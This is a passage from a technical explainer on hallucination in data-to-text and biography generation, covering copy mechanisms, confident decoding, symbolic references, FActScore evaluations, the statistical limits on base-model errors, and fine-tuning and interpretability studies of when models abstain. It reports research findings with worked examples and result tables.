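A copy mechanism is a part of the network that lets a generator take words directly from the table as it writes, whereas filtering, correcting and labelling change the data it learns from. Copying helps the generator reproduce the table's values accurately, but it does much less to stop it from inventing facts the table leaves out. For example, the pointer-generator that wrongly described Frank Lino as a criminal defense attorney had a copy mechanism.

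### How a pointer-generator chooses a word

See, Liu and Manning (2017) designed the pointer-generator in *Get To The Point* to summarise news articles, because earlier networks handled rare words badly. One article reported that Nigeria's incoming president, Muhammadu Buhari, was confident of thwarting criminals. A network that could not copy words from the article replaced his name with a marker for unknown words and wrote that his administration could "destabilize nigeria's economy". The pointer-generator copied both his name and the word "thwart".

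At each step, the network calculates two sets of probabilities. One covers the words in its vocabulary. The other covers the words in the source and comes from attention weights, which reflect how relevant each source word is to the next word of the output. A number between 0 and 1, called p_gen, determines how much each set counts:

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × P_copy(w)

P_copy(w) is the total attention weight on the occurrences of the word w in the source. It is zero if w isn't in the source, and P_vocab(w) is zero if w isn't in the vocabulary. The network recalculates p_gen at every step.

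Suppose the network has written "was a" in a biography, and the table gives the occupation "mycologist", which is too rare to be in the vocabulary. The network puts 90% of its attention on that word and sets p_gen to 0.2. As in the earlier example of 1,000 people, the vocabulary distribution gives "footballer" a probability of 0.28. The final probability of "mycologist" is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and that of "footballer" is 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.056.

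Now suppose the table has no occupation. The attention weights still have to add up to one, so they spread over whatever the table does contain. Say the largest weight is 0.3, on the birthplace "Brooklyn". The result then depends on p_gen:

| Table | p_gen | Probability of the best vocabulary word | Probability of the best copied word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the occupation | 0.20 | "footballer", 0.056 | "mycologist", 0.72 |
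| No occupation | 0.95 | "footballer", 0.27 | "Brooklyn", 0.015 |
| No occupation | 0.20 | "footballer", 0.056 | "Brooklyn", 0.24 |

The network invents an occupation when p_gen is high and writes "was a Brooklyn" when it is low. It fills the gap either way because the formula only determines where the next word comes from.

Training favours a high p_gen when the reference contains a word that the table lacks. If the reference contains "footballer" and the table doesn't, copying adds nothing to that word's probability, and the loss is 2.88 when p_gen is 0.2 but 1.32 when it is 0.95. References that include facts missing from their tables therefore train the network to generate words from its vocabulary when it finds nothing to copy.

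See and colleagues' network behaved as this account suggests. When it wrote summaries, p_gen averaged only 0.17, but it was highest at points of uncertainty, such as the start of a sentence or the join between two copied fragments. A news article also contains complete sentences, and the network copied whole ones 35% of the time. But an infobox has no "was a" to copy, so a biography generator has to take such words from its vocabulary.

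None of the words in "criminal defense attorney" appears in Lino's infobox, so all three must have come from the network's vocabulary. Tian and colleagues had limited that vocabulary to 5,000 words, which rules out inventions that need rare words but not those that use common ones. The limit doesn't stop the network from listing occupations either. The network described Thomas Edwards, a Welsh author, as "an English author" followed by two unknown-word markers where further occupations would go.

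### More copying in basketball reports

*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced the RotoWire dataset and compared two kinds of copying on it. In the first, ordinary words and table values share one probability distribution. In the second, the network first predicts whether to copy, and table values have their own distribution. With greedy decoding, 48% of the figures the first network stated matched the table, compared with 69% for the second. The second reached 72% on the test set with beam search. The paper reports no results for a network without copying, so the comparison shows that the design of the copy mechanism matters but not how much copying helps overall.

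Human judges also checked individual sentences and found an average of 3.05 supported facts and 1.48 contradicted ones per sentence from the second network, against 1.65 and 2.31 from the first. They did not count facts that the table could neither support nor contradict, so these averages don't measure how often the networks filled gaps in the source. In a report on a game in Salt Lake City, the second network wrote that the Houston Rockets won "in front of their home crowd". Wiseman and colleagues attribute the phrase to the language-model side of the network, since nothing in the statistics supported it.

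A stricter switch between copying and generating made the figures much more accurate. Iso, Uehara and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text*, built a network that makes a yes-or-no choice before each word about whether to copy from the table. If it copies, it selects a player or team and a statistic, and inserts that exact value. Otherwise, it picks a word from its vocabulary. It also tracks what it has already mentioned. About 94% of its figures matched the table, compared with 60% for Wiseman and colleagues' system retrained on the same data.

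But in a sample report on a game between Milwaukee and New York, this network wrote that Derrick Rose scored 11 points, when the table listed 15. It had grouped him with a teammate who did score 11. The report ended by mentioning an upcoming game against the Toronto Raptors, although the box score contains no schedule. Exact copying didn't prevent either error, because the network chose the wrong value in the first case and filled a gap with words it hadn't copied from the table in the second.

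Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *May the Force Be with Your Copy Mechanism*, trained the switch directly instead of letting the network work out when to copy. In their first version, called force-copy, the loss pushes the network to copy whenever the next word of the reference also appears in the source. In the second, it pushes the network to copy only if that word is also missing from the vocabulary. Both versions also train the attention weights to point to the matching word in the source. These are the results on RotoWire:

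| Source of the reports | Stated figures that match the table | Figures per report | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 87.1% | 21.0 | 16.3 |
| Force-copy | 93.3% | 24.3 | 15.8 |
| Force-copy for words outside the vocabulary | 95.4% | 27.4 | 14.2 |
| Human writers | 96.1% | 17.3 | 100 |

The most accurate network hardly copied at all. Every number in the test set was in its vocabulary, so it could generate the numbers instead. Choi and colleagues attribute its accuracy to training its attention weights to focus on the right part of the table. The gain therefore seems to come from finding the right value, whether the network then copies or generates it.

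They also checked whether copied numbers were more reliable than generated ones, using a narrower count of distinct numerical values. In the pointer-generator's reports, 80% of the numbers produced mainly by copying were right, compared with 78% of those produced mainly from the vocabulary. A RotoWire table has more than 600 entries, so a network can easily copy a real number that belongs to someone else.

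Force-copy training could even increase invention where the source has gaps. When a word in the reference is missing from the source, the loss for the switch is −ln(p_gen), which pushes p_gen towards 1. If a reference adds "footballer" to a table that lists no occupation, force-copy therefore explicitly trains the network to generate the word from its vocabulary. Choi and colleagues did not test this on biographies, and the RotoWire scores can't show whether it happens because they cover only statistics.

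### Copying phrases from other biographies

A system can copy the wording of its sentences as well as the values. The system in Wiseman, Backurs and Stratos (2021), *Data-to-text Generation by Splicing Together Nearest Neighbors*, retrieves 20 training sentences for each new table, chosen mainly because their own tables have similar slots. It builds a sentence by inserting phrases from the retrieved sentences or the table, and it can replace phrases it inserted earlier. For example, it might start with a sentence about another politician and then change the name and dates. It can also insert single words from a small vocabulary. On WikiBio, about 95% of the words in its output came from the table or a retrieved sentence.

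The researchers checked 50 of its WikiBio sentences by hand and compared them with those of an ordinary network that had a copy mechanism:

| Type of error | Spliced phrases | Ordinary network with copying |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact that the table neither supports nor contradicts | 6 | 5 |
| Contradicts a value in the table | 6 | 1 |
| Contradicts something the table only implies | 3 | 0 |

The sample is too small for the difference between 6 and 5 to be meaningful, but it provides no evidence that copying whole phrases reduces invention. The contradictions usually arose when the system inserted a phrase about someone else and then failed to replace it. Some of the implied contradictions involved a gender or nationality that the person's name strongly suggested.

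The way the researchers prepared the data may explain why the system still invented facts. To discourage it from transferring one person's details to another, they masked any phrase in a retrieved sentence that also appeared in that sentence's own table. This left the unsupported details unmasked. If a sentence names a football club that its table omits, the system can still copy the club's name into another footballer's biography. WikiBio's references contain many such details.

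### Confident decoding

Tian and colleagues tackled the vocabulary side directly. Their method, confident decoding, tries to detect when a network writes an informative word without using the table. It gives each word a confidence score:

C = A + (1 − A) × P_B

A is the attention score, the table's share in the choice of a word, which was low for invented words. With a for the vector (a list of numbers) from the table, h for the one from the sentence so far, v for their sum and ‖a‖ for the length of a, the score is

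A = ‖a‖ / [½ × (‖a‖ + ‖h‖ + ‖v‖)]

A ranges from 0, when the table contributes nothing, to 1, when the sentence so far contributes nothing. To make this measurement meaningful, the researchers kept information from the table out of h and let the attention weights add up to less than one, so that the network can attend to nothing. In a network with a copy mechanism, A becomes p_gen × A + (1 − p_gen), so a fully copied word scores 1.

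P_B is the probability of the word according to a second, smaller language model that doesn't read the table. This model learns the standard frame of a biography, such as "born" and "is a". During training, it receives a blurred version of words that depended heavily on the table, so that it doesn't learn, for example, that people called Walter are pilots. A word can therefore earn a high score in two ways, by depending on the table or by being part of the frame. Some made-up numbers show how this works:

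| Word | A | P_B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "born" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| "Brooklyn", from the table | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| "attorney", not in the table | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| "footballer", not in the table | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The last row suggests that this score, like Filippova's two-network noise score, would be worst at detecting the most common guesses. If the second model has learned that "footballer" often follows "is a", it treats the word partly as standard wording, and the score rises.

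The score first affects training. For each reference, the method keeps or skips each word at random, with

probability of keeping = C^ρ / (C^ρ + γ)

The network learns ρ and γ along with its other parameters. At the start, ρ is 0 and γ is 1, so every word has an even chance of being kept. On WikiBio, ρ rose to about 3.4. In the table above, that makes the odds of keeping "born" about 40 times those of keeping "attorney", and the odds of keeping "footballer" nearly five times as high as for "attorney".

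The generator trains only on the words that remain, which Tian and colleagues call a confident sub-sequence. With x for the table, y for the full reference, z for the kept words and Q for the probability of that selection, training minimises the average over random selections of

ln Q(z | y, x) − ln P(z | x)

The first term discourages the method from settling too firmly on one selection, and the second favours selections that the generator can predict from the table. The two scores improve together during training, without anyone labelling the unsupported words.

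Skipping words also explains the abrupt endings. If training regularly removes an unsupported occupation from the end of a reference, the generator learns that a biography can stop at "is an American", as Lino's sentence now does.

When generating text, the method also multiplies each word's probability by C^κ and rescales the results. On WikiBio, κ settled at about 0.65, so "attorney" would keep a little under half of its probability before rescaling, and "born" would keep about 95%.

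The method can also include a null token, a placeholder that replaces any word whose confidence falls below a threshold. The network continues from there but can't use two null tokens in a row, so the next word must be a confident one. The program deletes the null tokens once the sentence is complete.

People judged 500 sentences from each of these systems:

| System | Faithful | Table cells covered | Fluent | Average tokens |
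|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 79.6% | 39.4% | 93.6% | 19.1 |
| The same with confident decoding, no null token | 86.8% | 37.8% | 94.6% | 17.0 |
| Network without copying | 75.6% | 38.4% | 95.2% | 20.1 |
| The same with confident decoding, null threshold 0.5 | 79.4% | 38.7% | 97.0% | 19.3 |
| Null threshold 0.8 | 84.8% | 38.7% | 89.6% | 18.7 |
| Null threshold 0.8, longer sentences encouraged | 80.8% | 40.2% | 85.4% | 21.4 |

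Confident decoding removed about a third of the pointer-generator's unfaithful sentences and reduced coverage only slightly. The plain pointer-generator was 4 points more faithful than the network without copying, though the two also differed in other ways. Adding confident decoding and a strict null threshold to the network without copying made it 9 points more faithful. In these tests, learning to leave words out improved faithfulness more than being able to copy did.

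The null token makes the trade-off adjustable. At the lower threshold, it improved faithfulness, coverage and fluency together, but the output called Lino "an American actor", the kind of common guess that the score handles badly. At the higher threshold, the word "actor" was gone, and the sentence ended with "is a former American". Deleting a doubtful word can leave the rest of the sentence broken, and the share of fluent sentences fell by 7 points.

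Confidence also doesn't guarantee that words from the table make sense together. Thomas Edwards's table lists an English and Welsh dictionary as the work he is known for, but at the higher threshold the generator wrote that he "was a Welsh and Welsh dictionary".

In a separate test, Tian and colleagues replaced parts of their method for the pointer-generator one at a time and measured PARENT precision. The full method scored 79.5 and the plain pointer-generator 77.6. Training on whole references instead of sub-sequences caused the largest drop, to 78.3, while removing the C^κ adjustment barely changed the score. So most of the benefit came from not learning the unsupported words. Rebuffel and colleagues later achieved something similar by labelling words.

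### Placeholders and symbolic references

To fill in a template such as "[name] is a [occupation]", a program looks up each value in a table and inserts it. If the table has no occupation, the lookup fails, and the program can detect this and switch to other wording, as Chisholm and colleagues' templates did. In a pointer-generator, a missing row only changes some of the probabilities, so there is no failed lookup to detect.

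A template's fixed wording can still contain invented facts. Wiseman and colleagues also wrote a template program for RotoWire. Every report it produced ended with the same upcoming fixtures, a home game against the Dallas Mavericks for one team and an away game against the Bulls for the other. These fixtures were not in the data, but the program scored 99.3% for the accuracy of its statistics.

Writing good templates by hand is slow, and the results can be repetitive. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had a language model write a new template for each record, a method they call SymGen. The model receives the data in JSON and writes ordinary prose, but puts a field name in double braces wherever it would state a value. A program then replaces each field name with its value, so a reference to "visitor.city" becomes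 "Portland". Readers can hover over an inserted value to see where it came from.

In descriptions of 20 RotoWire games, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the right field for their SymGen references more than 99% of the time. Adding the links afterwards, by searching the finished text for matching values, was right only 35% to 46% of the time, because the same number can appear in many fields. SymGen references therefore largely prevent models from copying a real number from the wrong field.

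When a value is missing, the outcome depends on what the model writes. If it refers to an occupation field that doesn't exist, the program can print "undefined", so Lino becomes "an American undefined". A reader will notice this error, and a program could catch it and ask for a new sentence. The model could also leave out the occupation, or write "actor" as ordinary prose, which the program would print without checking. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the text around accurate references can still be wrong.

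They did not measure how often each of these happens. Between 0% and 4% of the biographies and basketball reports contained an undefined reference, depending on the model and prompt. But a misspelt field name also produces "undefined", and a low rate could mean either that the models left out missing facts or that they made them up in plain prose. Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 probably make fewer broken references, but they could still write a guess outside the braces.

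A test with obituaries comes closer to measuring invention. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues took records about 167 famous scientists, created versions with altered facts, and had GPT-3.5 write obituaries from both. They then asked questions about the fields in each record to check whether the obituary matched it. Without examples in the prompt, 72% of the answers matched with SymGen and 69% with ordinary prompting. With two examples, both methods scored about 79%. The questions covered only fields that had a value, so even this test didn't measure what GPT-3.5 wrote when information was missing.

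SymGen did speed up checking when 60 people looked for errors in basketball reports. They took 20% less time when the values had links, but they were no better at finding the errors. Each planted error was a reference to the wrong statistic, so the experiment didn't test whether links help people notice an invented fact in the surrounding prose, which has no links.

A stricter program could reject any factual word that has no matching entry in the data. It would catch "actor" in Lino's biography, but it would also reject "defeated" in a report that gives both teams' scores, or "footballer" for a Juventus midfielder. To allow these words, it would need to determine which facts a reader can reasonably infer from the data, and a lookup can't do that.

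## What happens when a language model writes about a person from memory?

When someone asks a language model for a person's biography without supplying any data, the model's only source is what it learned in training, so there is no table to check the result against. A gap in this source is a fact the model never learned. Nobody can list those gaps by inspecting the model, so researchers usually check the biography against Wikipedia or the web. This differs from checking it against the model's source, because a lucky guess can pass even if the model never learned the fact, and a true statement fails if the reference leaves it out.

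### Checking biographies fact by fact

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the best-known way of scoring such biographies. They gave three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by one of 183 names, all of people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. Other annotators then marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the person. The score is

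FActScore = average of (supported facts / all facts), over the biographies that the system agreed to write

| System | Prompts answered | Facts per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI, which searches the web | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

ChatGPT's biographies contained about 14 facts each that Wikipedia didn't support. The share of supported facts depended heavily on how often the person appeared in large collections of training text. For ChatGPT, it was about 80% for the most frequently mentioned people and 16% for the rarest. For PerplexityAI, it fell by about half, even though PerplexityAI could look people up.

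Facts near the end of a biography were less reliable than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest this is because biographies tend to start with facts that many texts repeat, such as nationality and profession, and because an early mistake can lead to later ones.

The score ignores refusals and omissions, so a system can raise it by writing less. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of refusals next to the score.

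OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives more recent figures than the 2023 ones. It reused the FActScore prompts but had another model, o3, list the relevant claims and check them on the web. According to its chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, 3.7% of claims by the reasoning version of GPT-5 were wrong when it had to rely on memory, compared with 24.2% for o3 and 5.6% for the older GPT-4o. Newer models had therefore not improved steadily on this task. With web access, the rate fell to 1.0% for GPT-5 and 5.7% for o3, according to the companion chart for browsing. None of these percentages is comparable with ChatGPT's 58.3%, because the checker, the evidence and the treatment of irrelevant facts all changed. Error rates also don't measure how many claims a model made or how often it declined to answer.

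*OpenFActScore* (2025) offers an open-source version of the original measure. VeriScore, another successor to that measure, counts only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore to compare five published training methods on the same eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Before this training, the model's biographies averaged 27.6 claims, of which web searches supported 12.0. No method improved the biographies substantially. The method with the highest precision (the share of claims that are supported) cut them to a single short sentence averaging 0.6 verifiable claims.

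Amatya and colleagues also found that the choice of evidence affected the scores more than the training method did. When they checked the claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Many of the "unsupported" claims are therefore true, and the scores are better for comparing systems than for estimating how many facts a model invents.

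### Facts that appear once in training

Some facts, such as a person's birthday, can't be worked out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

One explanation starts with Alan Turing's method for estimating how often something new will turn up. Suppose we read 1,000 obituaries, and 200 of them are about people who appear in no other obituary in the pile. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next obituary will be about someone who isn't in the pile. A model trained on the pile has no information about that person's birthday. If obituaries normally state a birthday, a model that imitates them will state one too, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

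Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the errors of a base model, which is a model that has only learned to imitate a large body of text. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, s, is the share of those examples that answer a question answered nowhere else in the data. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. To calculate it, we take all answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/E and compare how often they occur in the model's output and in real text.

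If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the limit is about 18%. With only a million examples, it drops to about 8% because the third term is larger. The limit is nearly tight, since Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm whose error rate is only slightly above s when N is large.

The facts that appear once indicate how often people who are missing from the training data will come up. They are not necessarily the facts the model gets wrong. The error rate also gives more weight to people whom texts mention often, so an 18% limit doesn't mean the model gets 18% of all people's birthdays wrong.

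The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way. That answer must be picked at random from equally likely possibilities and be unrelated to the answers to other questions. The proof also assumes that the training data contain no errors and that new questions resemble the training questions. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where the data contain mistakes or a fact can be worded in several ways.

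Birthdays fit these conditions well, but occupations are far from equally likely, and a name, a period or a nationality can offer clues to them. The formula also becomes uninformative when there are few possible answers. With ten possible nationalities, E is 9 and 2/E is about 22%, which more than cancels a singleton rate of 20%. The limit therefore explains an invented birth date much better than it explains an invented occupation such as "footballer".

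The lower limit also doesn't apply to a model that abstains. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" about every person missing from its training data, and correctly about everyone else. It makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, because it assigns full probability to "I don't know" where real texts state a date. In the obituary example, δ would be about 20%, and the lower limit would fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that errors are inevitable only for base models. They point out that a system combining a database of answers with a calculator could reply "I don't know" to every other question and never invent anything.

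Later training can make a model more likely to decline a question than guess. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly without web access. GPT-5's small reasoning model answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, so it declined about half of the questions. The statistical limit can't explain why one finished model guesses more than another. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing largely to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

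### Training answers that go beyond what the model knows

After the base model has learned from general text, developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Some of those answers contain facts that the model never learned. In question-answering experiments, Kang and colleagues found that the model's answers to unfamiliar questions then move towards the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning examples, even when those answers are "I don't know".

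The same thing happened with reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, the reward model increasingly rated unfamiliar answers as correct, whether or not they were, and it increasingly rated them as wrong when those examples were all wrong.

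Checking every fact in a biography during reinforcement learning is slow and expensive. A reward model can replace the check, but if it overrates unfamiliar claims, it rewards the generator for inventing them. Kang and colleagues compared two reward models for a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. One learned from texts by GPT-3.5, which included correct facts that Llama 2 could not have verified, and the other learned from Llama 2's own texts. An automatic version of FActScore scored both sets of texts, giving 2 points for each correct fact and −3 for each incorrect one. Llama 2 was usually wrong when it wrote about something unfamiliar, so the second reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

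| How the generator learned | True facts in biographies | True facts in film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the dataset's texts | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's own texts | 64% | 80% |

The generator trained with the cautious reward model produced at least as many true facts as the imitating model and far fewer false ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from writing less. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the imitating model described a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The other model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth. One weakness is that the same automatic measure supplied both the training scores and the final results. Amatya and colleagues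 also didn't include Kang and colleagues' method among the five they tried to reproduce, so their disappointing results are little evidence for or against it.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how learning new facts affects the facts a model already has. To test whether Google's PaLM 2 knew a fact, they asked it a question about that fact with ten different sets of example questions, and sampled further answers at random. They classed the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts.

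The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown examples did almost no harm if training stopped when accuracy on separate questions was highest, because the model had not yet learned most of them. They reduced accuracy when training continued past that point. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of the questions in its strongest category at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% once it had learned the whole training set. A model fine-tuned only on facts in its strongest category stayed above 98%.

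Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a simple formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

The formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy. A similar formula held for kinds of question absent from the training data, so learning where a place is could make the model worse at naming the founder of something else. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to give answers without a basis in its existing knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites another possible mechanism, in which newly learned names become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

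The two studies are compatible but measure different things. Kang and colleagues predict what a model will answer when it lacks a fact. Gekhman and colleagues mostly measure wrong answers to questions that the original model could sometimes answer correctly. In their main experiments, every training question had an ordinary answer, and in the run where they report how often the fine-tuned model answered, it answered every test question. Their accuracy figures therefore can't show whether unknown facts make a model more willing to guess.

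Gekhman and colleagues tested "I don't know" as an answer. In a dataset where half of the facts were unknown to the model, they replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know" and stopped training early. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Out of 100 questions, that means about 22 wrong answers instead of 57, but also 36 correct answers instead of 43, because the model declined some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. The study covered only one model and only short answers, so the exact trade-off may not carry over to biographies.

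### The parallel with divergent references

These training answers resemble the divergent references in table datasets. If an answer mentions an obscure birthday that the model never learned, the model can reduce its loss only by memorising the date or by learning that such texts state one. The habit of stating a date then carries over to new people.

The remedies are similar too. For table generators, Liu and colleagues added the missing facts to the source and left the references alone. For a model writing from memory, developers can remove unfamiliar facts from the training answers or replace them with an admission of ignorance. In Becker and colleagues' biographies, evidence supported more claims when the training answers contained only known facts.

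Divergence is much harder to find when the source is a model's memory. Anyone can compare a sentence with a table, but Gekhman and colleagues had to run their model 170 times per fact, or more than 15 million times in total, to estimate which facts it knew. The result also applies only to that model. A large model's memory may fully support a training answer that a small model's memory does not. Training a small model on a larger model's biographies is therefore risky, even if every statement in them is true.

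### Recognising a name

A model could avoid inventing many facts if it detected that it had no information about a person. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that Google's Gemma 2 models can do this. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They classed a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong.

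Some features were active almost only on known names, such as "LeBron James", and others almost only on unknown ones, such as the made-up player "Wilson Brown". These features worked across all four kinds of name and separated known from unknown names best in the middle layers of the network.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features' strength to see whether this affected the output. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could also refuse a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the model made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, about whom it had previously refused to answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

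The features also affected how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, normally collect facts associated with a name. These heads attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known ones.

Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku describes a similar mechanism, in which a "can't answer" response is the default and features for familiar names suppress it. This would explain why the model can refuse when a name is unfamiliar but answer when it is familiar, even if the particular fact is missing. The Gemma results support the general idea but not every detail, since the "unknown" feature affected refusals much more than the "known" one did.

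A model can detect a made-up name without acting on it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes an internal direction that perfectly separates fake names from real ones but makes the words that begin a refusal less likely. When asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, the model gave a probability of about 99% to "Nor", the start of the country's own name. This seems to conflict with the Gemma experiments, but those used an intervention about twice the size of the model's normal internal state. A signal at its natural strength may be too weak to change the answer, or the two studies may have found different signals.

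Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the competition between answering and declining directly. For each question, they took the model's scores for the next token and calculated

margin = highest score for a token that starts an answer − highest score for a token that starts an abstention

The sign of the margin matched the model's behaviour in 97.6% of cases. Across ten open models, the margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did distinguish them from answerable ones. But it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions (range 11% to 41%). The parts of the network that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers than the parts that favoured abstaining, which often failed to outweigh them. A small classifier using the activity of these parts made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than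 the margin did, so the models contained useful information that didn't affect their answers enough.

Two of the three question sets came with passages that lacked the information needed to answer, so they resemble a table with a missing row more than a question about an obscure person. But the margin covers only the first token of the reply, and a biography can begin with the person's name and reach its first missing fact twenty words later.

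### Knowing the name but not the fact

The three accounts describe different stages of training and fit together fairly well. Imitating general text teaches a base model to state facts as often as writers do. The Gemma features came from the base model, so the ability to distinguish known names from unknown ones can develop at that stage too. Fine-tuning then determines how the model uses that distinction. It learns to answer unfamiliar questions confidently or to say "I don't know", depending on which response the training examples give to such questions. All three accounts predict the drop in accuracy for rare people, so it can't help us choose between them.

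None of them fully explains what happens when a model knows only some facts about a person. The statistical limit concerns questions that the training data never answered, and it treats each fact as unrelated to the rest. Kang and colleagues say that their account applies to entirely unfamiliar examples and that partial familiarity needs more work. Ferrando and colleagues left out every name that fell between their two categories. A feature that recognises a name also provides only one signal per person, while a biography requires a separate decision about each fact, such as the birth date or the school.

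Partial knowledge is probably the most common case. Even for the people mentioned most often, about a fifth of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies lacked support in 2023. Models are also bad at judging what they know about a particular name. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked models which of two people or things they recognised better. Each model's choices followed how widely other models recognised the names, and had almost no relationship to its own record on names it demonstrably knew. The internal signal may depend on different features from these answers, but if it works in a similar way, a model may treat a famous person as known even when it lacks the fact it needs.

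Li and Shi also asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things, and told them to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise the name. Some models never refused and confidently made up their answers. The instruction evidently did not stop these models from inventing facts, even though it only required them to judge whether they recognised a name.

Results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model suggest that genre also matters. Amatya and colleagues found that, before the additional training, the model declined 81% of the SimpleQA questions, but when it wrote biographies it made nearly 16 claims per person that web searches did not support. "I don't know" is an obvious reply to a direct question but has no obvious place in a biography already under way. The comparison is only suggestive, because the questions and biographies covered different facts, and some of the unsupported claims were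 true. A controlled test would compare how the model handles the same obscure birthday in a direct question and in a biography.

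## What happens when a form requires every field to be filled?

A biography can leave out someone's birthday, but a form may have a box for it, and the software that reads the form may reject an empty box. Developers use language models to fill in many such forms, for example to turn emails into support tickets, invoices into accounting records, or customer requests into commands for another program.

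Programmers usually describe the form in a JSON schema. JSON is a text format that pairs field names with values. For each field, the schema gives the type of value, such as text or a number, and whether the field is required. It can limit a field to a closed list of permitted values, called an enum. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026), for example, uses a schema for IT support requests with fields for the employee's name and ID, the problem, its severity and the date. A required field has to appear in the output, but it can still show that information is missing if the schema permits a value such as null or "insufficient evidence".

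### How software enforces a schema

A developer can simply include the schema in the prompt, but the model may then ignore it. Constrained decoding makes that impossible. As *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes it, a second program checks every token in the vocabulary before the model picks the next one, and gives zero probability to any token that would break the rules. To save time, the software usually works out the permitted tokens in advance for every point in the form, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The decoder then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one:

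new probability of a permitted token = its old probability / total old probability of all permitted tokens

Suppose a form asks how people reacted to a post, and the source doesn't describe any reaction. Here are some made-up probabilities for the model's next word, treating each value as a single token:

| Value | No restriction | Closed list without an escape value | Closed list with an escape value |
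|---|---|---|---|
| "unknown" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| "insufficient_evidence" | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "mixed" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| "positive" | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| "negative" | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The unrestricted model gives 60% of the probability to answers that mean "unknown", but greedy decoding writes "mixed" under both closed lists. In the last column, it doesn't choose the escape value because the model favored other wordings of that answer. Rescaling never changes the ratio between two permitted tokens, so if "mixed" was more likely than the escape value before the restriction, it still is afterwards.

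### The same question in three formats

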